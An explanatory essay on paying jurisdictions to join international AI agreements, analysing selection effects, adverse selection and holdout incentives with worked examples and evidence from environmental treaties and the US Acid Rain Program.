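# Selection effects when jurisdictions are paid to join AI agreements

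## What is traded when a jurisdiction is paid to join an AI agreement?

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence offer governments chips, computing time, access to advanced models, or money if they join. Joining is voluntary, so the reward affects which governments join as well as how many. For example, a group of states that controls the supply of advanced AI chips might offer a yearly allocation to a government with no chip industry of its own. In return, that government would let inspectors into every large data centre on its territory to check what developers are training there.

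Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something close to this exchange. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and inspect members, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would also help members with skills and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, or the right to use them. The coalitions that governments have formed so far, including the US-led Pax Silica and the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, mostly ask members for other things, such as secure supply chains or alignment against a rival. These coalitions are useful evidence about who joins when there is something to gain, but much weaker evidence about whether a safety treaty would work.

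### The terms of the exchange

The parties are jurisdictions, meaning states or bodies such as the EU that can make and enforce rules on AI within their territory. The chips in the example are a side payment, which is anything of value that a jurisdiction gets for joining or complying, beyond what the agreement itself achieves. Lower risk from badly tested models is the purpose of the agreement, so it doesn't count as a side payment, and jurisdictions that don't join also get much of that benefit.

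Whether the offer works depends on the government's outside option, which is what it gets if it does not join, given what the others do. This option is better for a government that can buy similar chips from a rival supplier than for one that faces export controls. It also depends on who else has joined. If thirty neighbours accept inspections, a government that stays out enjoys some of the extra safety without opening its own data centres, and developers who dislike inspections may move there.

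Joining also costs something. The government has to hire staff, and its companies have to show outsiders what they are doing. Against that, membership may bring early warnings about dangerous models. The cost of compliance minus such gains, before any side payment, is the net cost of joining. The participation constraint is then the condition that joining must be worth at least as much as the outside option. With *p* for the side payment, *n* for the net cost and *v* for the outside option, a government joins if

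*p* − *n* ≥ *v*

Suppose the chips are worth $300 million to the government, inspections have a net cost of $50 million, and a rival supplier's offer without inspections is worth $200 million. Joining is worth $250 million, which is more than the rival's offer, so the government joins. If the rival raises its offer to $260 million, the government stays out, although its data centres and its view of AI risk haven't changed.

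If the chip offer were made to fifty governments, some would accept and others would refuse, because they differ in what they would give up by joining and in their alternatives. A systematic difference between those who join and those who do not, caused by the terms of the offer, is called a selection effect. For example, inspections of large data centres are a small burden for a country that has hardly any, so such countries are likely to be overrepresented among the members. When an offer mainly attracts those whose joining changes least, the selection effect is called adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where a policy at a single price tends to attract the customers most likely to claim.

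Adverse selection reduces additionality, the part of members' compliance that would not have happened without the payment. A country with no machines able to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can promise never to train one, keep the promise perfectly and collect the payment, with little or no additionality. If the payment consists of advanced chips, however, it may create the capacity that the promise restrains, and the promise then starts to matter. Either way, a perfect compliance record is poor evidence that a payment achieved anything.

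### What governments could receive

The fullest list of possible payments is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper groups the payments by stage of production into the resources that go into AI, access to finished systems, and the profits.

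Resources include compute, data, technical training and information about how to train models. Governments could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries, or pool computing hardware as European states pool particle physics equipment at CERN. Resources are the most attractive payment for a government that wants its own AI industry, but also the most likely to worry the payer, since the recipient can use the same chips for dangerous projects.

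Access means letting people use models that others have built, through applications or programming interfaces, perhaps at lower prices in poorer countries. Its obvious weakness as an inducement is that most governments already have it. Dennis and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all available in most of the world in January 2025; the countries that all three excluded were Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a short summary of the GovAI report by Clare, Manning and Dennis, adds that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models. In the terms above, *v* already includes most of what the payer is offering. Access becomes a serious inducement only when the supplier can offer models that outsiders cannot get.

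Profits could reach other countries as cash transfers, shares in AI companies or payments from a global fund. Money is the most flexible payment for the recipient. But it does little for a government that objects to others controlling the technology. Someone also has to persuade companies or taxpayers to pay.

Market access can also serve as payment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others in which an international body certifies states that meet common standards, and certified states restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Unlike handing over chips, this changes both sides of the participation constraint. Members gain market access and outsiders lose it, so *v* falls as *p* rises.

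Each of these payments is worth only what the recipient expects to get from it. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could go back on their commitments and leave recipients more dependent than before. A government that fears this will discount the offer, perhaps heavily.

### What they could give in return

A jurisdiction can be paid to adopt safety rules. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models above some threshold of training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Developers of these models would typically have to test them for dangerous capabilities and meet security and governance requirements. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold makes joining a real burden for many more countries, since most have nothing to regulate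 when the threshold is high.

A government might also, or instead, agree to compute monitoring. Chip sellers would report transfers, cloud companies would check who their customers are, and inspectors would visit data centres. More ambitious versions would build the monitoring into the hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the tools for this, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, are not yet good enough for governance. So most of what a government can credibly sell for now is reporting, customer checks and access for inspectors.

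A member may also be asked to adopt export controls, which restrict what it passes on to others. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States had to coordinate its restrictions on chips for China with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most demanding request is to give up frontier development altogether. Some treaty proposals would reserve the most powerful models for a joint international laboratory, or ban them until better safety methods exist.

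### Why anyone would share

There are three arguments for sharing AI's benefits, and the first two don't depend on treaties. The first is about development, since AI could speed up growth in poorer countries, but weak digital infrastructure may delay it there. The second is about fairness, since a few rich countries, China and the owners of AI companies might otherwise keep most of the gains and control. The third is inducement, or paying governments to accept rules they would otherwise refuse.

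Dennis and colleagues use slightly different categories: inclusive growth, technological self-determination and geopolitics. They describe the first two as altruistic. The geopolitical category includes inducement, along with winning allies and markets.

The selection question arises directly only when a payment is an inducement, meant to change what a jurisdiction does about AI. Such a payment achieves nothing if the jurisdiction would have acted the same way without it. If the aim is instead to help poor countries, the same payment succeeds as long as poor countries come forward, whatever they would have done about AI.

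In practice, the motives for paying are mixed. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI to build AI skills and widen access to AI in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest that such commitments may also make recipients more willing to side with the donor on AI governance. Such a programme can be good aid even if it is a poor inducement, so it would be unfair to judge it only as an inducement.

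### Who has something to trade

Some jurisdictions develop frontier AI, some host or could host a lot of compute, and most mostly use systems built elsewhere. These groups overlap. The EU, for example, has some developers and some data centres, and it can also set terms for foreign companies that want to sell in its market.

Most frontier development happens in the United States and China. Poleg charted a database of notable models up to August 2026 from the research group Epoch AI, and found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute for the frontier models in it. Dennis and colleagues also mention companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates that were trying to reach the frontier in early 2025. Almost any serious safety rule requires these jurisdictions to give something up.

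Hosts matter because a country can enforce its laws more easily on machines inside its borders than on machines abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins make this argument in *Compute North vs. Compute South* and sort countries by the chips that public cloud companies offer there. The "Compute North" has chips suited to training models, the "Compute South" has chips better suited to running finished ones, and the "Compute Desert" has no public cloud compute.

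Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe that total almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 gigawatts forecast for Europe in 2031. Some may not go ahead. But a jurisdiction that hosts such projects and stays outside an agreement could become an AI haven, attracting AI activity by having looser rules than others.

However, hosting data centres does not give a jurisdiction full control over them. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 data centres outside the United States to see which foreign governments might have legal authority over the operators. American companies run about 48% of the projects by investment value, a rough proxy for computing capacity. A host may therefore be selling inspection rights that the US government could already partly obtain by regulating those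 companies.

Countries that mainly use AI have the least to inspect. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*, Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI compute. Governments there can still offer rules on how people use AI, diplomatic support, and a promise not to become havens later.

### How compute is distributed

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the most recent estimates by country, published in October 2026 and drawn from customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips China makes itself), and roughly 18% in all other countries.

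The American share is growing. It reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China's share is higher, at about 18%, if one counts chips instead of their performance, because China relies more on weaker chips.

Smuggling makes the Chinese figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2023) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. A government can also get smuggled chips without joining an agreement, so a legal allocation is worth less as a payment where smuggled chips are plentiful.

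Lehdonvirta and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found in October 2023 that six large cloud companies had data-centre clusters, or "cloud regions", in 39 countries. Of those countries, 30 had regions with the graphics processors that AI work needs. A later Oxford study, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI data centres in 33 countries.

These counts can be misleading. In the 2023 census, China had 27 regions with graphics processors and the United States had 22, but eight American regions and no Chinese ones offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for AI training. The method also shows only where a type of chip is available, not how many there are, a limitation that OECD's *AI compute* acknowledges for similar data.

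### Why the number of signatories says little

The number of parties to a treaty, like the number of cloud regions, is a poor measure of how much compute is involved. If every member of the United Nations except the United States and China signed a treaty on large training runs, it would have 191 parties, but on Epoch AI's figures they would host at most about 18% of the compute acquired since 2022. A treaty between only the United States and China would cover about 82%. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty they recommend would have to include both countries to be effective.

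Weighting members by compute is a better measure, but a government that would have followed the rules unpaid still counts in full. The measure also reflects only where the machines are now, and a future haven may have very few today.

The right weights depend on the rule, too. If an agreement aims to stop people from using AI for fraud, a populous country with few data centres may matter a great deal. If it aims to control who can buy chips, a jurisdiction's place in the supply chain matters most. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so Taiwan's signature would probably be worth more for that purpose than the signatures of all the jurisdictions in the Compute Desert.

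## Which jurisdictions accept a fixed offer?

The simplest way to pay jurisdictions is to offer all of them the same amount, and a small model shows who accepts. Let *n*ᵢ be jurisdiction *i*'s net cost of joining and *r*ᵢ its share of the risk that the agreement aims to reduce. Assume for now that staying out is worth nothing, so that *v* = 0 in the participation constraint. The jurisdiction then accepts a payment *t* if

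*t* ≥ *n*ᵢ

The risk removed is the sum of *r*ᵢ over the accepting jurisdictions with *n*ᵢ > 0. Governments with *n*ᵢ ≤ 0 gain from the rules even without a payment, so they would have complied anyway.

The model is crude because it assumes that each jurisdiction makes one yes-or-no choice, that every member complies fully, and that no jurisdiction's choice affects another's. In practice, a government may hold out because others have joined.

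### An example with six jurisdictions

The figures below are invented. Net costs are in billions of dollars a year.

| Jurisdiction | Net cost of joining | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1% |
| B | 1 | 2% |
| C | 2 | 3% |
| D | 4 | 9% |
| E | 15 | 25% |
| F | 60 | 60% |

A could be a country that has almost no AI industry and would welcome early warnings about dangerous models. F could be home to several frontier developers.

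Four of the six jurisdictions (A, B, C and D) accept an offer of $4 billion a year each, which costs $16 billion a year in total. They account for only 15% of the risk, and A would have complied anyway, so the payments remove 14% of the risk.

Of the $16 billion, $9 billion is also rent, the part of a payment beyond what it took to make the recipient join. A would have joined for nothing, so its whole $4 billion is rent. B gets $3 billion of rent, C gets $2 billion and D gets none.

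To win E, the payer has to raise the offer to $15 billion for every jurisdiction. This adds $59 billion to the bill, of which $15 billion goes to E and $44 billion goes to four jurisdictions that had already agreed to join. Winning F costs much more.

| Uniform offer ($bn) | Members | Total bill ($bn) | Rent ($bn) | Risk removed | Bill if each member got only its own cost ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
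| 4 | A to D | 16 | 9 | 14% | 7 |
| 15 | A to E | 75 | 53 | 39% | 22 |
| 60 | A to F | 360 | 278 | 99% | 82 |

These rents can prevent worthwhile deals. Suppose the payer values each percentage point of risk removed at $2 billion a year. E's membership is then worth $50 billion and costs E $15 billion, while F's is worth $120 billion and costs F $60 billion, so both should join. But at a uniform price, the payer does best with the $4 billion offer, which buys $28 billion of benefit for $16 billion. The $15 billion offer buys $78 billion of benefit for $75 billion, and the $60 billion offer would lose the payer $162 billion. So 85% of the risk stays outside the agreement, even though removing it would be worth more than twice its cost to E and F.

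### When selection helps

Adverse selection appears in this example because costs and risk shares rise together, with a correlation of 0.99. Voluntary joining alone wouldn't cause it.

If the risk shares are reversed, so that A has 60% of the risk, B 25%, C 9%, D 3%, E 2% and F 1%, the $4 billion offer wins the same four jurisdictions for the same $16 billion, but they now account for 97% of the risk. A would still have complied unpaid, so the payments remove 37% of the risk, nearly all of the 40% that any payment could have removed. In the original example, the same offer removed 14% out of a possible 99%. If all six jurisdictions had equal shares, it would remove half of the total risk.

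For rules on frontier training, the original example is probably more realistic, since the United States and China have the most risk to remove and also the most to give up. A high compute threshold strengthens this correlation between risk and sacrifice, because countries with no training runs above the threshold account for little of the risk and would give up little by joining.

Possible future havens are an exception. A country with few data centres today may lose little by promising inspections, particularly if its government doesn't expect to attract much AI development. If developers would otherwise have moved there, the promise could be very valuable. A fixed offer would easily attract such a country, and its participation would be worth paying for.

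A jurisdiction that can comply cheaply also doesn't necessarily have a low net cost. *Side Payments or Exemptions* (Sheeran 2006) models two countries that benefit equally from reducing emissions, although one can do it more cheaply. If that country's marginal costs are β times lower, a treaty that minimizes total cost requires it to reduce emissions β times as much as the other.

Once β reaches about 2.8, the cheaper country does better with no treaty and will sign only for a side payment. The exact figure depends on the cost and benefit curves that Sheeran chose. But in AI agreements too, *n*ᵢ depends on what the agreement requires of each member, so a country where inspections are easy could still refuse if the agreement put most of the inspected data centres there.

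### Why not pay each jurisdiction its own cost?

Paying each jurisdiction its own cost would eliminate the rent, but the payer would have to know those costs. It can see some differences, such as that F has more data centres than B, so it could offer F more. Even this may be politically awkward. Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, points out that uniform targets look fair, and that it may be hard to give different subsidies to developing countries that compete for the same aid.

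The rest of the cost is harder for outsiders to estimate. A government knows better than they do how much its companies would lose by opening their data centres, what its security services would object to, and whether it was planning similar rules anyway.

If the payer asks each government what joining would cost, each has a reason to overstate the amount. Suppose the payer promises to cover any cost that a government reports, up to $15 billion. B's true cost is $1 billion, but it can report $15 billion and keep the difference. If A, C and D do the same, the payer spends $75 billion on five members, the same as with a uniform offer. The payer could reject claims that seem inflated, but it would sometimes reject E, whose claim is true.

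Kerr worked out the best offer a payer can make in this position. In the model, a "core" of countries already cooperates to protect something like the ozone layer and wants to pay another country to help. That country chooses how much protection to provide, and each unit costs it μ on top of other costs that everyone can observe. If the core also knows μ, it can pay just enough to get the efficient amount of protection.

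When only the country knows μ, the core can offer a menu of contracts, each combining an amount of protection with a payment. The contract meant for a high-cost country has to pay enough to cover high costs. A low-cost country could choose that contract, provide the same modest amount of protection and keep the surplus. To persuade it to provide more, the core has to leave it at least as well off as it would be under the high-cost contract.

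The core can reduce this rent by asking less of high-cost countries, because a smaller contract is less tempting to a low-cost one. If μ is equally likely to be anywhere between a lowest value α and a highest value β, Kerr's condition for the best menu amounts to treating a country with cost μ as if its cost were

μ + (μ − α)

For example, if costs range from 1 to 15, the core treats a cost of 1 as 1, a cost of 4 as 7, and a cost of 15 as 29. It therefore asks too little of every country except the one with the lowest cost. The lowest-cost country gets the largest rent, and the highest-cost country gets none. With the menu, the core keeps high-cost countries but gets less from them than it should, which is a milder form of the problem with the uniform offer, which lost E and F completely.

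### Signing before anyone knows the costs

Kerr's main suggestion is to sign the contract before countries learn their own costs, when they have no private information about them. Each country accepts an obligation on entry in return for payments that depend on what it later does. The core recovers the expected rents through the entry obligation, so it no longer needs to distort the contracts to keep rents down. Countries whose costs turn out to be low gain overall. Those with high costs may lose overall, but the later payments still give them a reason to comply.

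As Kerr acknowledges, it would be hard to persuade poor countries to accept an entry obligation that requires them to pay rich ones a large sum now in return for uncertain payments later. A promise to comply in future is easier to get, but it is worth less if nobody expects to enforce it.

Kerr sees some of this in the 1990 London Amendments to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many developing countries still knew little about their own use of these chemicals when they agreed to give them up, and some of the treaty fund's first payments helped them find out. But some governments had private information, and Kerr thinks those that knew their value to the agreement could bargain hardest. It was also uncertain what joining would require, because developing countries had a ten-year grace period and it wasn't clear how firmly others would hold them to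 their targets afterwards.

A government may also demand more because the agreement needs its participation, regardless of its costs. Kerr recommends paying such a government a lump sum at the start. A better rate for each unit of effort would distort how much work each country does.

For AI, this is a reason to make offers early, to governments that don't yet know whether they will host large projects. The reason is weaker for the United States and China, which already have large AI industries and probably know a good deal about what they would lose by joining.

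### What happened when power plants could opt in

Kerr's argument is theoretical, but American power plants provide some evidence of how a voluntary offer works when participants know more than the payer. *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Montero, 1999) studies the US Acid Rain Program, which gave power plants tradable allowances, each allowing one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. From 1995 to 1999 the programme was compulsory for 263 of the dirtiest large generating units, and their owners could enter other units voluntarily.

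A unit that opted in received allowances based on its past emissions, roughly those of 1988. Past emissions served as a baseline, an estimate of what the unit would have emitted without the programme. Owners could sell any allowances they didn't need or use them at other plants.

Owners could profit from this in two ways. They could reduce emissions cheaply and free up allowances, which was the purpose of the scheme. Or, if a unit's emissions had already fallen for some other reason, they received spare allowances without making any further cuts.

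In the MIT working paper behind the article, Montero counts 182 units that opted in out of 620 eligible. Joining led them to cut an estimated 226,000 tons in 1995, with a 95% confidence interval from 74,000 to 378,000. They also received about 250,000 more allowances than they would have needed without any cuts, which permitted extra emissions elsewhere, either that year or later.

Between 1985 and 1993, emissions from the units that later joined fell by 29%, while emissions from the other eligible units rose by 19%. Montero attributes little of the general decline in emissions to the programme and most of it to lower rail charges, which had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper for plants in the Midwest.

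Montero also used a statistical model to separate the reasons for joining. An average coal-fired unit had a 32% chance of opting in, which rose to 84% if its excess allowances were one standard deviation above average. Low costs also mattered. Units with high emission rates, which usually had more low-cost ways to reduce emissions, were considerably more likely to join.

After environmental groups complained, regulators had tried to prevent this by tightening the rules so that each baseline used the lowest of four measures of a unit's emission rate. But regulators had to set the rules years in advance, while owners could see how the coal market developed before deciding.

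There is strong evidence that the offer attracted units with generous baselines, but it is less clear whether it did harm overall, because that depends heavily on the value of cleaner air. Montero estimates that the offer saved $16.7 million by moving cuts to units where they were cheaper and another $32.3 million because the excess allowances let owners avoid some cuts entirely. If each ton does $300 of damage, the extra pollution did about $51 million of damage, which leaves a net loss of $2 million, with a range from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million. With the US Environmental Protection Agency's much higher estimate of damage per ton, the loss could be several hundred million dollars.

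Other voluntary programmes had different results. Montero cites a 1996 study by Arora and Cason that found no adverse selection in the agency's 33/50 programme. When the Acid Rain Program invited industrial plants to join under another provision, only three found it profitable, so the main problem there was low participation.

An AI agreement that paid governments for keeping their training compute below a forecast would risk the same mistake. A government whose AI industry had stalled could collect the money without changing anything. That government would be like A in the model, but the payer might mistake it for D or E.

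### Does it help to sign up whole countries?

Owners in the Acid Rain Program could choose which units to enter. In *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs*, van Benthem and Kerr (2013) examine what happens if entire regions or countries have to join as a whole. They model payments to people for not clearing forests, but consider the results equally applicable to climate agreements between rich and poor countries.

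In the model, owners know whether clearing a plot would be profitable, but the payer has only a rough estimate. The payer wants to pay owners only for forest they would otherwise clear. Because its estimates are imperfect, it pays for some forest that was never in danger and refuses to pay for some plots that the owners then clear.

van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger is Better*, an earlier working paper, simulated groups of different sizes. When owners decided separately for each plot, 45% of the credits went to forest that would have survived anyway. If they had to enter ten plots together or none, the share fell to 27%, and with a hundred plots it was 2%. Moving from single plots to groups of a hundred saved about two-thirds more forest, and the total payment fell slightly.

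Larger groups help partly because errors about individual plots tend to cancel out. Owners also can't enter only the plots whose baselines happen to favour them. The second advantage would apply to AI too. A government that could choose which data centres to open to inspectors would probably choose those with the least to find, so an agreement should cover all the large ones in the country.

The first advantage is less certain, because errors don't cancel out when they have a common cause. In the same simulations, the share of wasted credits in groups of a hundred rose from 2% to 38% when van Benthem and Kerr made both the profits from clearing and the errors very similar on neighbouring plots (a correlation of 0.99). Simulations in *The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* (Millard-Ball, 2013) suggested that a scheme with one baseline for a country's whole transport sector would probably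 be very unattractive in practice, because future emissions are uncertain.

Forecasts of national AI compute are likely to have this problem, because a change in chip prices or export controls would affect most of a country's data centres at once. Averaging across countries wouldn't help much either. The United States and China matter so much more than the others that a payer's errors about smaller countries are unlikely to offset a large error about either of them.

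### Paying everyone, or paying less

A payer could avoid estimating baselines by paying for every plot that stays forested. Van Benthem and Kerr show that this produces the efficient amount of forest, because nobody stays out over a mistaken baseline. However, the payer also pays for all the forest that was never in danger. In their main simulation, the payer spends about ten times what a perfectly informed payer would spend to save the same forest.

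Reducing the payment saves money but makes selection worse. Owners who were going to keep their forest anyway will accept almost any price, so those who drop out are the ones who would have given something up to join. The same happens with the six jurisdictions. At $4 billion, four join, and three of them needed paying. At $1 billion, only A and B join. At $500 million, only A joins, and the payment achieves nothing.

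A stricter baseline also saves money, and in most of the cases that van Benthem and Kerr consider realistic, it reduces the share of payments wasted. But some participants who would have made real changes no longer find it worthwhile to join.

The payer also has a participation constraint, since it can decline to make the offer. van Benthem and Kerr conclude that any efficient scheme acceptable to both sides must include lower payments, stricter baselines or both, so it will fall short of the ideal result. In the six-jurisdiction example, F would join for $1 billion per percentage point of risk. But a uniform offer also raises everyone else's payment, so the payer would prefer the $60 billion offer to the $15 billion one only if it valued each point at more than $4.75 billion.

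## Why might payments encourage others to hold out?

The value of staying out, the outside option *v*, depends on what the other jurisdictions do, although the six-jurisdiction example assumed it was always zero. An outsider shares in the extra safety that members create, and the payer may be willing to offer it more than the others got. Both make it more attractive to be a holdout, a jurisdiction that stays out because it is better off outside or because it expects a better offer.

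### Why large coalitions fall apart

The standard model comes from environmental economics. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements can survive when nobody can force a country to stay. They looked for a stable coalition, which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

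A simple version has *n* identical countries. Each chooses an amount of effort *q*, which for AI might be the care it takes over risky training runs. All countries benefit from the total effort *Q*, but each bears the cost of its own. Country *i*'s payoff is

*Q* − *q*ᵢ²/2

A country acting alone chooses an effort of 1, because any further effort would cost it more than it gets back. Members of a coalition of *k* countries take account of the benefit to all *k* of them, so each chooses an effort of *k*. The total is then *k*² from the members and *n* − *k* from the outsiders, and the payoffs are

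member: *k*²/2 + *n* − *k*

outsider: *k*² + *n* − *k* − 1/2

A member that leaves becomes an outsider facing a coalition of *k* − 1. Subtracting what it would get by staying from what it would get by leaving gives

(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2

A country's gain from leaving is negative in a coalition of two, zero in a coalition of three and positive in any larger one, so no coalition of more than three countries is stable. The figures below are for ten countries.

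| Coalition size | Payoff from staying in | Payoff from leaving | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 12 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 | 22 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 | 100 |

A country that leaves a coalition of four saves 7.5 in costs but loses only 6 in benefits, because it reduces its own effort by three and the other three members reduce theirs by one each. As the coalition grows, a country saves more by leaving, and the other members' cuts in effort offset a smaller share of that saving.

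If all ten countries cooperated, each would get 50 instead of the 9.5 it gets with no agreement. But the stable coalition of three achieves only about 12% of that gain. The limit of exactly three depends on the formulas chosen here, but Barrett found more generally that stable coalitions tend to be small when there is a lot to gain from cooperation.

### Could the members pay a fourth country?

A fourth country would lose 1.5 by joining, while the three existing members would gain 2.5 each, or 7.5 in total. The members could pay the newcomer 1.5 between them and still gain 6, so a payment appears to solve the problem.

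The payment removes the newcomer's incentive to stay out, but each original member would then have 13.5 after paying its share and could get 15.5 by leaving. No other division of the money would keep all four countries in, because they have 56 between them and would need 62 to give each one as much as it could get by leaving. Money from outside the coalition could fill the gap, but each outsider would prefer that the others pay.

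Payments enlarge the coalition if its first members are bound to stay. Three bound countries could pay two newcomers 4 each, raising total effort from 16 to 30, and still gain 10 overall. They could also attract four newcomers at 12 each, but the payments would use up their entire gain. The price per newcomer rises with the size of the coalition because countries benefit more from staying out of a larger one.

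It is hard to see what would bind the first three to their commitment. *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004) points out that it is almost trivial that payments work once some countries are committed to cooperate regardless, and that such a commitment doesn't fit an agreement that has to enforce itself. The same doubt would apply to a country that pays others to join an AI agreement. Its own developers might press it to leave once enough rivals had accepted limits, and another government that expected this would be less willing to accept limits in exchange for future payments.

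### What changes when countries differ?

Models that assume identical countries describe climate policy poorly, and AI even more poorly. Barrett (2001), in *International Cooperation for Sale*, modelled rich and poor countries that each decide whether to pollute or cut pollution, with higher costs and benefits for the rich. Payments greatly increased cooperation when countries were very different, but did almost nothing when they were alike. Strong differences in effect commit some countries to staying out unless they are paid, so the rich countries can't hope they will join for free.

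This result may be fragile. Sælen's *Side-payments* reports Fujita's (2006) criticism that Barrett's equilibrium exists only in a very narrow range of cases, which does not include Barrett's own numerical example.

The effect of payments also depends on how countries differ. In *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) modeled countries that could choose any level of effort. They found that payments don't help much if countries differ only in how costly effort is. As the coalition grows, the low-cost members become more tempted to leave, and the high-cost members don't gain enough to pay them to stay. With payments, only a coalition of two countries was stable.

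Payments work better if countries differ in how much they value the result. Suppose one country values each unit of effort at 5 and three others value it at 1. A coalition of all four would choose an effort of 8 each. The first country would gain 70.5 from staying in, and the others would need 21.5 each, or 64.5 in total, to stay. So the first country could pay them all and still have 6 left.

On these assumptions, a single such country can hold together a coalition of four if it values effort at least 4.2 times as much as the others do, and a coalition of ten if it values effort about 19 times as much. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge give lower thresholds of about 3.7 and 16, but these don't follow from their own cost functions. If the country values effort 4 times as much as the others, the coalition of four is still 1.5 short. Sælen mentions that Glanemann (2012) also alleged errors in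 the published version. The general pattern, that payments buy more cooperation when one country cares much more than the others, still holds after the correction.

For AI, this suggests that a coalition needs a payer that is unusually worried about the risks or has an unusual amount to lose from them. Finding members that would give up little by complying is less useful.

### A simulation with real countries

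Sælen used data on 168 countries to simulate a climate club whose members each spend 1% of GDP on cutting emissions. The EU counted as one actor. A few "enthusiastic" founders paid others to join, starting with the candidate that offered the most benefit relative to the compensation it needed.

The results depended heavily on the size of the benefits. If a worldwide club would bring benefits worth twice its cost, and only the founders paid, the United States, China and the EU could sustain a club by founding it together. It would cover 85% of emissions and require payments of $115 billion a year. No single founder or pair of founders from among the three could do the same.

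If the benefits were three times the cost, the United States alone could build a club covering 67% of emissions for $65 billion a year. If later members helped pay, the club would cover almost all emissions, whichever of the three founded it.

Differences between countries made this possible. With countries' real differences in GDP, emissions and vulnerability to climate change, a club could succeed once benefits were about 1.8 times costs. When Sælen made all countries the same in these respects, benefits had to be 34 times costs.

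These numbers are encouraging, but the simulation leaves out much of the holdout problem. Founders stay as long as they are better off than with no club, even if they would gain more by leaving, so Sælen largely assumes the commitment that was missing above. Other countries accept a payment that just covers their cost of joining and don't ask for more. Each member always spends 1% of GDP, so the payment a country requires doesn't rise as the club grows.

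Sælen also assumes that everyone complies, and cites Finus's argument that payments make compliance easier to enforce for recipients but harder for donors. A recipient that cheats loses its future payments, while a donor that cheats saves both its effort and its payments. Even the benefit for enforcement among recipients is uncertain when the payment is in chips, because a government that has already received its chips has less to lose by cheating than one that depends on yearly payments.

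### Can a fund punish those who leave?

In the ten-country example, leaving is attractive because the other nine countries keep contributing almost as much as before. Kornek and Edenhofer (2020) show in *The strategic dimension of financing global public goods* that a compensation fund can change this, even when all countries are identical.

In their best design, the others compensate members with above-average costs, at a rate that rises with the number of members. When all ten countries belong, each bears only a tenth of the cost of any extra effort, so it chooses the ideal effort of 10. When one leaves, the rate falls and each remaining member halves its effort to 5. The country that left gets 45.5, less than the 50 it had as a member. Without the fund, it would have got 81.5.

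No money changes hands when all members make the same effort. The fund works by changing what each country would pay or receive if it did something different.

The design of the fund therefore matters. Kornek and Edenhofer found that funds with a fixed budget, such as the Green Climate Fund, deterred free-riding least of the three kinds they compared. When a member leaves such a fund, fewer countries share the money, which partly offsets the weaker incentive to make an effort. A fixed stock of chips for members of an AI agreement would have a similar weakness.

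The better fund would be hard to copy for AI, because running it requires knowing each member's total costs. Kornek and Edenhofer acknowledge that these costs are difficult to measure even for emissions cuts, and a government could easily exaggerate what it had lost by delaying a training run. A member could also refuse to pay what it owed, so Kornek and Edenhofer suggest collecting deposits in advance.

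### Waiting to be paid

Payments can also do harm before anyone signs. Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*, consider countries that have some reason to join even without payment. A country that stays out may damage its reputation or its other relations, and the damage grows with the number of members. If this pressure is strong enough, it can sustain a fairly large agreement.

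Now suppose the members also pay outsiders to reduce their emissions. An outsider gets its costs covered and benefits from the reductions that other outsiders are paid to make, while a member bears its own costs and helps pay the outsiders'. The prospect of payment therefore makes signing less attractive.

In Hoel and Schneider's example with 100 countries, 54 sign the agreement if there are no payments and only three sign if there are. Those three pay the other 97 to reduce their emissions, but they can't afford to buy large reductions. When the ideal policy would cut emissions by 90%, emissions fall by about 27% without payments and by less than 4% with payments.

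With eight or fewer countries, all of them sign in either case. The size of the effect also depends on how the cost of staying out rises with membership, and Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge think the result depends critically on this part of the model. Hoel and Schneider say that policy recommendations should be drawn from the example only with caution. But they also ignore the possibility that an official system for paying outsiders may make staying out more respectable, which could make matters worse.

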